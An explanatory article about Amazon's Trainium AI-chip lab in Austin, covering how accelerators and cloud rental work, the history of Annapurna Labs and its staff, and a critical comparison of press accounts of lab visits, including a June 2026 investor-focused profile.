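# Amazon's Trainium chip lab in Austin, Texas

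## What is the Austin lab, and what does it make?

At the Austin lab in Texas, engineers design and test Trainium, Amazon's family of chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The lab belongs to Annapurna Labs, the chip design unit that Amazon bought in 2015. It drew attention in 2026 because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had promised to use Trainium at very large scale. In *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*, an article on Amazon's own news site, Schultz put Anthropic's commitment at up to five gigawatts of Trainium chips and OpenAI's at two. A large nuclear reactor generates about one gigawatt of electric power. Several reporters toured the site, and Erlichman profiled it in June for the Canadian business channel BNN Bloomberg in *Inside the lab where Amazon is taking on Nvidia*.

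Amazon says the lab consists of offices, workshops and a small data centre. It occupies the ninth floor of a building in The Domain, an affluent part of Austin, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's secretive AI weapon* (2024). Erlichman wrote that it was in an industrial park, which is presumably a looser description of the same place. Annapurna's largest lab is in Tel Aviv, and more of its staff work in Toronto.

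Annapurna is no longer part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing power. Since December 2025 it has been in a separate organisation under Peter DeSantis, who reports directly to Amazon's chief executive (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*). Customers still use the chips through AWS.

### How a cloud company rents out chips

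A cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) owns data centres full of computers and sells time on them over the internet. AWS buys, houses, powers and repairs the machines, and customers log in remotely to run their programs.

AWS usually rents out virtual machines, which it calls instances. Each is a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. A small program called a hypervisor divides the server's memory and processors among several customers and keeps them isolated from one another. It also assigns any AI chips in the server to particular virtual machines, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. The first Trainium instances had up to 16 chips, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn1 Instances*. For larger jobs, AWS offers the UltraServer, which links Trainium chips closely enough to work as one machine. The current version holds up to 144 chips.

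The price depends on how firmly the customer commits. On-demand customers pay for what they use and can stop at any time. Reserved customers get a discount for committing to a longer term, and spot customers pay less for spare machines that AWS may reclaim. AWS offered the first instances with its own AI chips on all three terms. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, told Erlichman that customers can rent the chips by the hour, by the year or on a contract of several years. AWS also rents out Nvidia's chips, so customers can choose between them without buying either.

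Renting also leaves Annapurna responsible for the hardware after it leaves the lab. After a visit to Austin, Goldman (2025) reported in *Inside Amazon's stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet* that Annapurna sets the chips' voltages and frequencies and watches for signs of trouble. If a chip looks likely to fail, the system shuts it down and starts a replacement.

### Training and inference

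Customers rent AI chips for two different jobs. One is training. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training sets them. The computer takes a passage of text, uses the current parameters to predict the next word, compares the prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

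Mark Carroll, Annapurna's head of engineering, told Ávila in *Texas at heart of Amazon's AI push in United States* that training a leading model can take hundreds of thousands of chips running together for weeks. A failure during that time can force the developer to go back to an earlier point in the training, or even to start again.

Inference means using the finished model to produce answers. The parameters stay fixed, and requests arrive in a stream, each needing far fewer chips than a training run. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) divides the work on each request into two steps. First, in prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt and any attached files. Then, in decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

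Prefill and decode strain different parts of the hardware. During prefill, the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so arithmetic speed is the main limit. During decode, it has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token and does comparatively little arithmetic with them, so memory speed matters more.

Training and inference also make different demands on software. A company that serves a model to the public changes the model's structure slowly, while researchers who train models try many structures and need software that can handle all of them. In *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, Chen and Patel (2026) give this difference as the reason Trainium long suited inference better than research.

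### What an AI accelerator does

Training and inference both rely on multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. *All About Rooflines*, from How To Scale Your Model, describes a deep learning model as in effect a series of these multiplications. An AI accelerator is a chip built to do them quickly.

A small case shows what the work consists of. Suppose a prompt has two tokens and the model represents each by two numbers (a real one uses thousands). The first token is (1, 2) and the second is (3, 4), and these are the rows of the first matrix. The second matrix holds four of the model's parameters, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). To get the top left number of the result, multiply the first row of the first matrix by the first column of the second, pair by pair, and add: 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The other three follow in the same way:

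- top right: 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22
- bottom left: 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43
- bottom right: 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50

That makes eight multiplications and four additions. Each is simple, but the number of multiplications grows with the cube of the matrix's width, so multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices takes about 2.1 million.

Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, a guide to Google's own AI accelerator, explains why an ordinary processor, or CPU (central processing unit), spends much of its time waiting. For every calculation, the processor loads values from memory, calculates with them and stores the result, and memory is slow compared with arithmetic. In the example, a processor that did the multiplications one by one would fetch two numbers for each, or sixteen fetches for a problem that contains only eight numbers.

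Many accelerators avoid the repeated fetching by passing numbers along a grid of simple units, each of which can multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Engineers call the grid a systolic array. The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit* follows a two-by-two multiplication through a grid of four units. The rows of the first matrix enter from the left and move right, the columns of the second enter from the top and move down, and the second row and second column each start one step late. With the numbers above, the running totals build up like this:

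| Step | Top left unit | Top right unit | Bottom left unit | Bottom right unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 3 × 5 = 15 | – |
| 3 | done | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 3 × 6 = 18 |
| 4 | done | done | done | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

The grid finishes in four steps instead of eight, and it fetches each number from memory once. This modest saving grows quickly with size. A 128 by 128 grid would need 382 steps for the 2.1 million multiplications and about 33,000 fetches, while the one-by-one method needs over four million fetches. Real CPUs do somewhat better than the one-by-one method because they keep recently used numbers nearby and do several multiplications at once, but the gap is still large.

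The first generation of Trainium has grids of this size, 128 rows by 128 columns, according to AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI*. They use a variant of the scheme in which the grid loads one matrix and holds it still, then streams the other through.

Google Cloud points out that its accelerator is too specialised to run a word processor or execute a bank transaction, so an AI server also needs an ordinary processor. The grid is also hard to program. *NeuronMM* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that getting high performance from Trainium is challenging, partly because the data has to be laid out in memory in a particular way.

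### Nvidia, GPUs and CUDA

Nvidia is the leading supplier of AI accelerators. Its chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were first built to draw images, a task that, like AI, requires many small calculations at once. Google Cloud says a typical modern GPU has between 2,500 and 5,000 arithmetic units, each of which must still fetch its numbers from nearby memory and put the results back. But Google rents out a competing design, and its account omits the dedicated matrix units that Nvidia has built into its data-centre GPUs since 2017. Because of those units, a GPU and a chip like Trainium differ less from each other than either does from a CPU.

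CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming its GPUs. Its tools and ready-made routines turn a developer's code into instructions the chip can run. Nvidia spent years building it, and it has become the default for AI development worldwide. Amazon's equivalent for its own AI chips is Neuron.

### Who designs the chips and who manufactures them

The manufacturer of Trainium is TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes chips to other companies' designs at its plants in Taiwan. Neither the Austin lab nor any other Annapurna site is a chip factory. Erlichman saw no clean rooms there, the dust-free halls where chips are made.

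This split is normal in the industry, and Nvidia relies on TSMC in the same way. A modern chip plant costs tens of billions of dollars and has to stay busy to pay for itself, which is easier with orders from many customers. The designer decides what circuits the chip should contain and how they connect, checks the design in simulation, and sends the manufacturer a file with the exact layout of every layer. TSMC builds up those layers on silicon discs, using light to print the patterns, and the discs are then cut into separate chips. The designer tests the first samples before volume production begins.

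The Austin lab makes designs, software and tested machines. During Ávila's visit, engineers were running UltraServers with 144 Trainium chips through a routine check before delivery.

The phrase "3-nanometre chip" also comes from the manufacturer's process, and it refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, or "process node". A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. Until about the 1990s, the number in a process's name matched the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off. Manufacturers later found other ways to fit more transistors into the same area, and they kept lowering the number with each generation even though it no longer matched the size of any part of the chip. On a 3-nanometre process, the gates of neighbouring transistors are about 45 to 50 nanometres apart.

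The newest Trainium chip is made with a newer process than its predecessor. Erlichman wrote that the technology inside "shrank from 5 nanometers to 3 nanometers", but those figures don't measure the size of the change. If every dimension had shrunk in that proportion, nearly 2.8 times as many transistors would fit into the same area. TSMC has advertised a gain of about 1.6 to 1.7 times for logic circuits, the parts that calculate. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon unveils 192-core Graviton5 CPU with massive 180 MB L3 cache* uses the more careful wording "3nm-class process".

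### The four chip families

Annapurna has designed four families of chips for AWS. Nitro is the set of chips and software that handle networking, storage and virtual machines in AWS servers, which frees the main processor for the customer's work. Graviton is a general-purpose server processor that runs websites, databases and ordinary applications. Inferentia is Amazon's earlier AI accelerator, built for inference only. Trainium is Amazon's current family of AI accelerators, which customers use for both training and inference.

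When SiliconANGLE visited in 2024, the Austin lab housed the hardware and software engineers for Trainium, Inferentia and the servers that hold them. Its work on Graviton was mainly software, because the primary hardware design took place in Israel.

The names Inferentia and Trainium originally matched the chips' jobs, inference and training, and Amazon has explained them that way, but AWS now presents Trainium as a family for both. Schultz's list of Amazon's chip families in the summer of 2026 included Trainium, Graviton and Nitro but not Inferentia, which AWS still offers to customers.

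By early December 2026, customers could rent Trainium2 and Trainium3, and Amazon planned to launch Trainium4 in 2027. On 1 December, AWS began a limited preview of Trainium3SR, a system that pairs Trainium3 with a second chip built around SRAM, a small, very fast memory on the chip itself. Trainium3 handles prefill, which processes the prompt, and the second chip handles decode, which generates the response and is the step slowed most by memory access.

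## What did the June 2026 profile report?

Erlichman's article, published on 24 June 2026 in BNN Bloomberg's Ticker Take section, combines a tour of the Austin lab with an argument about Amazon's value to investors. Erlichman and Caroline Lesley, who present a YouTube show also called Ticker Take, spent a day at the lab. Only about a fifth of the article describes what they saw there, and most of the rest explains why the chips matter to Amazon's business.

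### The day at the lab

Erlichman found the lab unassuming. It had glass doors like those of any company office, and engineers sat inside at workstations among whiteboards covered in diagrams. They used test rigs to run prototype chips for the first time, before large-scale manufacture. A rack of Trainium servers looked to him like ordinary computer equipment, with black boxes, fans and cables.

Lesley asked Kris King, the lab's director, about some small dots on one of the chips. They were voltage probes, points where engineers can check that electricity moves through the chip as intended. Erlichman admitted that the detail was mundane, but he thought it showed how painstaking the work is and how little of it outsiders see.

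King also held up a Trainium3 chip beside its predecessor. The two looked almost identical, although Erlichman reported that the newer one performs 4.4 times as well. (Further down, he put the gain at up to four times.)

The visitors then spoke with Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, who told them, "We're not trying to replace Nvidia." Diamant called Nvidia's chips "fantastic" and said Amazon would keep offering both companies' chips for many years. Asked whether Amazon might one day sell its own chips to outside customers, Diamant did not rule it out.

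### The argument for investors

Erlichman's central claim is that Amazon is building one of the most important businesses in technology and that some investors haven't noticed yet. AWS used to buy enormous numbers of chips from other companies, so each chip Amazon designed itself lowered its costs. Graviton and Nitro saved money this way for years. Trainium applies the same idea to AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed up as customers. Because AWS rents the chips out, they bring in recurring revenue instead of a single payment. Erlichman supports this with figures for revenue, capital spending and savings, many of them from Amazon itself.

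The article's introduction describes Amazon as quickly becoming a credible rival to Nvidia. But Erlichman, who called the contest "a race to control cost", answered "no" when he considered whether Amazon could dethrone Nvidia. Nvidia still dominates the market, CUDA is the default software, and most companies that use Trainium also buy plenty of Nvidia's chips. Amazon's and Nvidia's interests also overlap because Nvidia has invested $10 billion in Anthropic, a major Trainium customer.

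Amazon can be a rival in this sense without having the better chip. Trainium gives AWS something to offer when GPUs are scarce or expensive, and it lets Amazon keep more of the profit. The news site Semafor made a similar argument after its own visit in March 2025, saying that Trainium only has to do well enough to draw some customers away and make Amazon less dependent on Nvidia.

The claim about inattentive investors is weaker. The same article calls Amazon one of the most beloved stocks on Wall Street, and BNN Bloomberg's companion page about the visit is titled *The most loved stock on Wall Street* (2026). Investors might like the company and still undervalue its chips, but Erlichman cited no survey or analyst's valuation to show that they do.

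Erlichman counted three families of Amazon chips and left out Inferentia. In a sentence about Amazon's AI chips, he named Meta, Uber, Stripe, Snap, Pinterest and Lyft, but only as AWS clients, so the list does not establish that any of them uses Trainium. He also wrote that Amazon does not sell the chips, but it will start doing so in late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026).

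### What kind of article it is

The profile is an investor column. Erlichman used to anchor BNN Bloomberg's morning programme and is now an outside contributor to the channel. His main work is Ticker Take, which he founded with his wife, Lesley, and which covers investing and financial literacy. He has more than 1.5 million online followers, according to BNN Bloomberg's biographical page, *Jon Erlichman*.

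Ziafati (2024) reported in *Former BNN anchor, Global X start financial YouTube channel* that the show began in October 2024 with an asset manager, Global X Investments Canada, as its exclusive investment fund sponsor. Bell Media, which owns BNN Bloomberg, announced a deal in September 2025 to distribute the show (Roush, 2025). These partnerships help explain why an article about a chip lab spends so long on the share price, though none of them ties the show to Amazon.

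The visit required Amazon's permission. In *Stealth chips and sleepovers*, an issue of her newsletter, Lesley wrote that theirs was the only Canadian outlet to get inside and that they had to hold the footage for a week. She did not say who set the date, but Amazon probably did, since companies often grant access in return for an agreed publication time. The trip produced one film about the lab and another about Amazon's shares, which Lesley described as "the so-what for your portfolio".

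Erlichman quoted Diamant and a shareholder letter by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and paraphrased King. He quoted no one outside Amazon, such as customers, rivals or independent analysts, and cited no outside test results. The article is therefore good evidence of what Amazon's staff showed and told two visitors, but poor evidence of how well the chips perform or how much money they save.

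The dated photographs of the lab, credited to Noah Berger in 2025 and 2022, are also older than the visit. The 2022 picture accompanies the closing passage about racks of Trainium servers, but it cannot show the current machines because Amazon did not unveil even Trainium2 until late 2023. Amazon probably supplied these pictures, since an earlier Time article about the lab, *Inside Amazon’s Race to Build the AI Industry’s Biggest Datacenters*, credits a photograph to "Noah Berger/Annapurna Labs". Reuters and AFP, by contrast, published pictures of the lab by their own photographers.

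### How earlier visitors described the lab

Reporters had toured the lab for years before Erlichman arrived. A Reuters journalist visited in July 2024, and TechCentral carried the report. Bloomberg's account, *Amazon Prepares to Go ‘Toe to Toe’ With Nvidia in AI Hardware* (2024), appeared in Bloomberg Law that November, three days before SiliconANGLE's. Semafor, Fortune and Time followed in the spring of 2025, and AFP in February 2026.

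| Published | Report | What the visitor saw |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | TechCentral (Reuters) | Half a dozen engineers testing a closely guarded server design |
| November 2024 | Bloomberg Law | Long benches strewn with circuit boards, cooling fans and cables |
| November 2024 | SiliconANGLE | A "Quiet Lab" and a "Loud Lab" at opposite ends of one floor |
| March 2025 | Semafor | Racks of Trainium2 chips blowing out hot air |
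| April 2025 | Goldman (Fortune) | An engineer soldering at a microscope, and stress tests on seven-foot servers |
| April 2025 | Time | A silicon disc holding about 100 chips, and a working rack of 64 |
| February 2026 | Ávila (AFP) | UltraServers of 144 chips running before delivery |
| June 2026 | Erlichman | Workstations, test rigs, and Trainium3 beside its predecessor |

Erlichman's account agrees with the others on most points, but the others make the lab seem more like a hardware workshop. Erlichman described the work in Austin as design and called the lab quiet. SiliconANGLE, Goldman and Time all described a room so noisy that people wear ear protection, and Ávila heard a "deafening roar". Erlichman may have meant "quiet" figuratively, or he may have spent his time in the other room.

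The earlier reports also differ in how much they drew on sources outside Amazon. Semafor cited a Business Insider story about internal Amazon documents. According to one, from April 2024, Trainium use among AWS's largest customers was 0.5% of their Nvidia GPU use. Goldman interviewed two outside analysts, one of whom, Daniel Newman, said the jury was still out on Amazon's AI chips. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, told her that some basic functions had not worked correctly when he first tried Trainium. Time reported that many in the industry considered Google's chips superior to Amazon's.

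Erlichman could also have strengthened his case with favourable evidence from a customer. Capital Brief's *Inside Amazon's quest to build an AI chip empire*, based on another visit in 2025, reported that the start-up Poolside had moved nearly $1 million a month in spending from Nvidia's chips to Trainium2. Poolside's co-founder, Eiso Kant, said the newer chips compared very well on cost and performance.

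Other reporters also relied on the company. The Reuters and AFP reports quote only Amazon's staff about the chips, and the one analyst in SiliconANGLE's article, Shelly Kramer, worked for SiliconANGLE's sister firm, theCUBE Research. The lack of outside opinion matters more in the profile because it recommends a view of Amazon's business to potential investors, while the agency reports are short news items.

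### Where the lab is

Sources describe the lab's location differently. Erlichman places it in an industrial park, and SiliconANGLE puts it on the ninth floor of a building in The Domain. Bloomberg Law describes a "bland north Austin neighborhood" of office towers, while *Take a look inside the lab where AWS makes custom chips*, an Amazon publicity page, places the lab on the outskirts of the city.

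The Domain fits all of these descriptions except Erlichman's. It is a mixed-use development in north Austin that people call a "second downtown", according to The Real Deal's *Amazon delivers jobs, picks up office space in Austin* (2021). About 3,000 Amazon employees worked in several buildings there that year. Its mix of shops, homes and corporate offices could easily strike one reporter as affluent and another as bland. Bloomberg's reporter also noted that the workbenches overlooked the suburbs, which suggests the lab is on a high floor.

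The lab could in principle have moved between late 2024 and June 2026. Amazon's new 18-storey building in The Domain was finished in 2025, but the architect's description of it, WRNS Studio's *Amazon Austin*, lists offices, an events centre and a café, and no laboratories.

Building records suggest that lab work continued elsewhere in the district. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *AUS 13 Lab TI* (2025) covers the conversion of a storage room at 11601 Alterra Parkway into a server lab, with work scheduled from June to October 2025. The estimated cost was $600,000 for 375 square feet, or $1,600 per square foot. An office project in the same building cost about $49 per square foot, based on the estimate in the department's *Amazon- Kuiper Expansion* (2024). The difference suggests heavy power and cooling equipment. But neither record mentions Annapurna, and the office project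 was for Kuiper, Amazon's satellite business, so the server lab may belong to another team.

None of the visitors mentioned a move, so the lab is most likely still in The Domain. Erlichman describes glass doors, which suit an office building better than an industrial unit.

### Publicity for a secretive unit

Before Amazon bought Annapurna, the start-up avoided publicity so thoroughly that it barely had a website, according to *The stealthy lab cooking up Amazon's secret sauce* (Cohen, 2025). Co-founder Nafea Bshara told Goldman in 2025 that the team still deliberately avoids attention. He contrasted this with Nvidia's splashy events and said that Annapurna preferred to "let the product and value speak for themselves".

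But by then the lab was receiving visitors regularly. CNBC filmed there in 2023. Newman, the analyst whom Goldman later quoted, had also toured it with a colleague, Patrick Moorhead. In Futurum Group's *AWS Chip Lab Tour*, Moorhead called the access "unprecedented" and marvelled that Amazon had let them photograph circuit boards. Analysts from RedMonk, a research firm that studies software developers, visited around the start of 2024. RedMonk's *AI and Custom Silicon at Annapurna Labs* disclosed that AWS paid for their travel and sponsored the video that followed. Erlichman's article does not say who paid for his trip. Including the press tours, the lab had received at least twelve visits by June 2026.

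The reports often describe the lab as a modest, untidy start-up inside a giant company, an image Amazon encourages. RedMonk's Kelly Fitzpatrick recalled that the analysts had heard the lab called "scrappy" several times before they arrived, and Amazon's publicity page uses the same word. Rami Sinno, an engineering director who met reporters from at least five outlets, joked to Goldman about "mad scientists" and calls the lab "organized chaos" on Amazon's page. The clutter was real, as Bloomberg Law described circuit boards smeared with thermal paste, but it also suits a company that wants its chips to seem cheap and practical.

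The lab's secrecy has also become part of its appeal. Amazon advertises the lab's "stealthy setup" on a page that invites the public to look inside, and Lesley promoted her film as a look at a "stealth AI chip lab". The timing of coverage can also help. The Bloomberg and SiliconANGLE reports appeared in the eight days before AWS's annual conference in December 2024, where observers expected new AI chips. Kramer said in SiliconANGLE's article that Amazon was doing impressive work in AI and needed to tell its stories more effectively.

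Amazon still limits what it tells visitors. Sinno could say little to SiliconANGLE about the projects in the Loud Lab. In 2025 the company would not tell Time how many chips it would put into Project Rainier, its group of data centres for Anthropic, or what the project would cost. An outsider could have used those two numbers to estimate the project's cost per chip, including buildings and equipment.

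## How did Amazon come to design chips in Austin, and who does the work?

Amazon's Austin chip lab has two origins. In 2014, Amazon recruited a group of chip engineers there after a local chip company ran out of money. It later bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli start-up that supplied the lab's name and several of its senior engineers.

### The start-up in Israel

Nafea Bshara and Hrvoye "Billy" Bilic founded Annapurna in 2011 with Avigdor Willenz, who had founded the chip company Galileo. Bshara had worked at Galileo and became a vice president at Marvell, which bought Galileo in 2000. Globes' *Nafea Bshara* reports that Bilic grew up in Yugoslavia, fled the war there and arrived in Israel with no money. They named the company after a mountain in Nepal that they had hoped to climb together as a test of their partnership. They never went, because their investors wanted them to start work,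 according to *Amazon Plans to Rival Nvidia With Its Own AI Chips* (Day, King and Bass, 2024), another version of Bloomberg's article about the lab.

James Hamilton, an engineer who had led Amazon's switch from purchased servers to its own designs, made the case for designing chips. The switch had gone well enough that Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, asked what else the company might design. In August 2013, Hamilton answered in a paper for Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, that "all paths lead to us having a semiconductor design team."

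Hamilton reasoned that more and more of a server's functions were moving onto its chips, so a company that only bought chips would lose control of what its servers could do and what they cost. He favoured the processor architecture of Arm, a British company whose designs run most smartphones. Phones sold in such large numbers that their sales would fund research, which he expected to lead to better server processors.

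About a month later, Hamilton met Bshara at a bar in Seattle. GeekWire, which took both men back there in 2023, reported that Bshara had printed his slides at a UPS shop and sat where nobody else could see them. Hamilton asked whether Annapurna could make an Arm processor for servers. Bshara said the market wasn't ready, and the two companies began with Nitro instead.

Virtual machines on the same server compete for shared parts, and some customers wanted the performance of a machine to themselves. Nitro helped by moving AWS's own work off the main processor and onto a separate card. The first version used a chip adapted from a Cavium design, and Annapurna's chips became the basis of the second. By late 2023 Amazon had more than 20 million Nitro chips in use.

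Amazon bought its supplier in January 2015. Press reports usually put the price at $350 million, though some estimates are slightly higher. Abbott and Bizo, in *Amazon's chip deal highlights new exit ramp for silicon startups*, gave a range of $350 million to $375 million at the time, and CTech puts it at about $370 million. After touring the Austin lab, Moorhead guessed in Futurum Group's programme that AWS must be spending a billion dollars a year on chip development, far more than the purchase price.

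When Amazon bought Annapurna, little was publicly known about its products beyond some chips in basic storage systems. Abbott and Bizo expected the start-up to give up its wider ambitions and become an internal design team, as P.A. Semi had done after Apple bought it in 2008. They expected it to work on storage and, later, networking, and did not mention AI.

### The team in Austin

Calxeda, a start-up in Austin, tried to build Arm chips for servers but ran out of money at the end of 2013. By May 2014 at least five of its engineers were working for AWS. AIwire's *Is Amazon Making Its Own ARM Server Chips?* (2014) traced them through their LinkedIn profiles. David Borland, a co-founder of Calxeda, had worked at Marvell, Intel and AMD. Mark Davis had been Calxeda's chief architect. Danny Marquette and Tom Volpe had both worked at Motorola and Analog Devices, and Bianca Nagy had designed server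 boards at Dell.

CRN's *Amazon Aims To Design Its Own Server Chips* cited a report that Amazon was building a chip design centre in Austin for AWS. When Amazon bought Annapurna the following January, Abbott and Bizo described Davis as managing a new Austin team for hardware engineering and "silicon optimization".

Amazon declined to comment on the hiring, so the best evidence of why it chose Austin is the engineers' careers. Motorola's chip business, AMD, Intel and Dell all had large engineering operations in or near the city, so unusually many people there could design processors and the servers around them. When Calxeda collapsed, a team that had already built Arm server chips together became available, and Amazon could hire them without asking anyone to move.

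It could also offer them a guaranteed customer, which Calxeda had lacked. The work looked affordable too. AIwire quoted Andrew Feldman, an AMD executive, as saying in 2013 that an Arm server processor took eighteen months and $40 million to develop, compared with four years and $400 million for an x86 processor, the type that Intel and AMD sold. AMD was preparing its own Arm chips, so Feldman had a reason to make them sound easy to develop. Even so, a tenfold difference in cost helps explain why a cloud company might try.

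The 2014 team probably became part of Annapurna's Austin operation after the purchase, but Amazon's recent histories of its chip business begin with Annapurna and leave out the Calxeda engineers.

The lab is newer than the team. SiliconANGLE reports that construction began during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which would mean 2020 at the earliest. The planners had to allow for pandemic working conditions as well as the machines' requirements.

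### From Nitro to Trainium

Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of Amazon's chips, gave his own version of this history on 16 September 2026, in a conversation at the AI Infra Summit with Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Amazon's summary, *Inside a decade of Amazon chip design, built workload by workload* (Amazon, 2026), traces each family of chips to a workload (a kind of job that customers run) that existing hardware handled badly.

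In this account, Amazon developed Nitro because some customers wanted a machine to themselves. Graviton followed from about 2016, when yearly improvements in general-purpose processors were slowing. Amazon had years of records of how its own databases and web services used processors, and DeSantis said these guided designers better than small artificial tests. Amazon developed Inferentia and Trainium for AI, and leading AI customers helped shape the later chips.

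DeSantis's version explains how Amazon tuned its chips better than it explains why Amazon wanted them. Earlier accounts of the chips' origins are more complicated. Hamilton argued for a chip team in general, citing cost and control. According to Day and colleagues, the AI chips began when Jassy asked Hamilton again what else Amazon could make, and Annapurna assigned four engineers to look into it in late 2016. Jassy said in 2023 that Amazon had started on AI chips partly because there was "only one viable option in the market" and supply was scarce.

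Graviton was a secret at first. Ali Saidi, its technical lead, joined AWS around the start of 2017. He recalled his instructions in an IEEE Spectrum interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *How Amazon's Secret Weapon in Chip Design is Amazon*: "We're going to build some Arm servers. Tell no one." Hamilton reminded Bshara of his objection in the Seattle bar, and Bshara agreed that the market was now ready. The processor came out in 2018. It cost less to run than comparable Intel chips, and it made Amazon one of TSMC's ten largest customers. By November 2024, AWS had more than two million Graviton chips in its data centres.

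The AI chips had a slower start. The four engineers at Annapurna began work on an AI chip a few months before Google researchers published the paper that introduced the transformer, the structure behind today's large language models. Their chip, Inferentia, later handled requests to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. DeSantis said it suited the AI work of 2018 to 2021, but that language models then needed something different.

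Amazon's summary of his talk goes straight from Inferentia to Trainium2 and Trainium3, leaving out the first Trainium, which is easy to overlook. Demand for Amazon's AI chips was low enough at first that customers could get them immediately, while they waited weeks for large batches of Nvidia's. Moorhead learned on his tour that Annapurna's Inferentia2 was the same chip as the first Trainium, set up and packaged differently for inference.

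That made Trainium2 the third generation of Amazon's AI chips. Naveen Rao, a chip industry veteran at the software company Databricks, told Day and colleagues that the third generation determines whether a product succeeds, and that he had never seen an exception. Rao was also a customer, since Databricks had just agreed to use Trainium. Trainium2 did succeed, at least in volume, with more than a million chips in use for Anthropic's models by 2026.

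Published dates for the chips often disagree, usually because AWS announces an AI chip a year or more before customers can rent it:

| Chip | Announced | Available to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Graviton | November 2018 | November 2018 |
| Inferentia | November 2018 | December 2019 |
| Trainium | December 2020 | October 2022 |
| Trainium2 | November 2023 | December 2024 |
| Trainium3 | December 2024 | December 2025 |

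Amazon announced Inferentia in 2018, the date Ávila gives, and released it in 2019, the date Goldman gives. Both writers date the first Trainium to 2020, but customers could not use it for almost two more years. Capital Brief wrote that AWS launched Trainium2 in December 2024, although the company had shown it to the public a year earlier.

Carroll, Annapurna's head of engineering, told Ávila that the first Trainium took about 18 months to create and the second took nine. But the second was released 26 months after the first, so the nine months must cover only part of the work, perhaps from a settled design to working samples. The next release came 12 months later.

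### Which site does what

People at the Austin lab design chips but also do plenty of other work, and Annapurna does a good deal of its design elsewhere. When Erlichman wrote, "What happens in Austin is design," he was contrasting the lab with TSMC's plants in Taiwan, and in that sense he was right.

A team in Israel does the main hardware design for Graviton. Saidi, then a senior principal engineer, told SiliconANGLE that the team also does some of the firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Annapurna employs hundreds of people in Israel, according to CTech. They don't all work at the Tel Aviv lab, since Amazon's recruitment page features one in Haifa.

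Sources differ on the other North American sites. Moorhead named Austin and Cupertino, California, as the two key locations for developing Amazon's chips, apparently counting only those in the United States. The recruitment page adds Boston. Software engineers in Israel and in Canada, where Annapurna has its Toronto office, use a private network to run diagnostics on chips and boards in Austin's Quiet Lab.

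Engineers in Austin help design Trainium. Annapurna Labs says in a job advertisement that its Austin team "develops custom silicon" on site, and Day and colleagues described Rami Sinno, then the lab's best-known engineer, as in charge of chip design and testing. It is less clear how much of the circuit design the Austin engineers do. CTech credits Annapurna with Trainium in an article about its Israeli business, but doesn't say which offices did what, and the chip's chief architect came from the original Israeli company. Most likely, several sites share the design and Austin has the largest role in turning the chips into servers.

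Much of what visitors saw was the work of turning chips into servers. Semafor called the site a "design and testing facility", which is more accurate than Erlichman's one-word description.

The work has also been moving closer to manufacturing. In April 2026 Annapurna advertised for someone to build and lead a new lab in Austin (*Lead Engineer for Manufacturing and Datacenter Lab, Trainium Manufacturing, Quality and Reliability*, 2026). The job is to connect the outside companies that build Trainium hardware with the AWS data centres that run it, so that faults in service lead to changes in production. Amazon evidently wants engineers in Austin to oversee those manufacturers.

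In an interview excerpted by Slashdot, Sinno explained why Annapurna mixes chip design with software and testing. He said the company has to deliver complete servers, so an engineer who can see the whole system may be able to fix a circuitry problem with a few lines of code. By that reasoning, separating the three kinds of work would be a mistake, and the layout of the Austin lab follows the same logic by putting them all on one floor.

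### The people

Much of the lab's work is programming. Its director, Kristopher King, is also a senior software development manager, according to Erlichman. According to Amazon's page about the lab, many of the people at its desks write the layers of software that make the chips usable.

Diamant, chief architect of Inferentia and Trainium, worked at Annapurna as an engineer and project manager before Amazon bought it. He has a master's degree from the Technion, Israel's leading technical university, and more than 200 patents, according to SuperDataScience's *SDS 691*. He is now a vice president and distinguished engineer, one of Amazon's highest technical ranks. Bshara held the same title when GeekWire interviewed him in 2023, and he was still speaking for Annapurna in 2025. Either may work outside Texas. Diamant met Erlichman in Austin, but Bshara moved from Israel to the San Francisco Bay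 Area in the early 2000s.

Until 2025, most visitors to the lab met Sinno. Born in Lebanon, he had spent decades in the chip industry and worked on chips for BlackBerry phones. While working at Arm in Austin, he coached his son's team in a robotics competition. The children built an app that used machine learning to spot algae in photographs of the city's lakes, and Sinno was struck by how much they could do with a laptop. He joined Amazon in 2019 to help lead its AI chip work.

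SiliconANGLE wrote that Sinno had been on the project "since its inception". That can be true only of Trainium, because Annapurna started working on AI chips in 2016 and announced Inferentia before he arrived. A photo caption in Goldman's article calls him head of Annapurna Labs, but the text describes him as an engineering director, which matches what he told other reporters.

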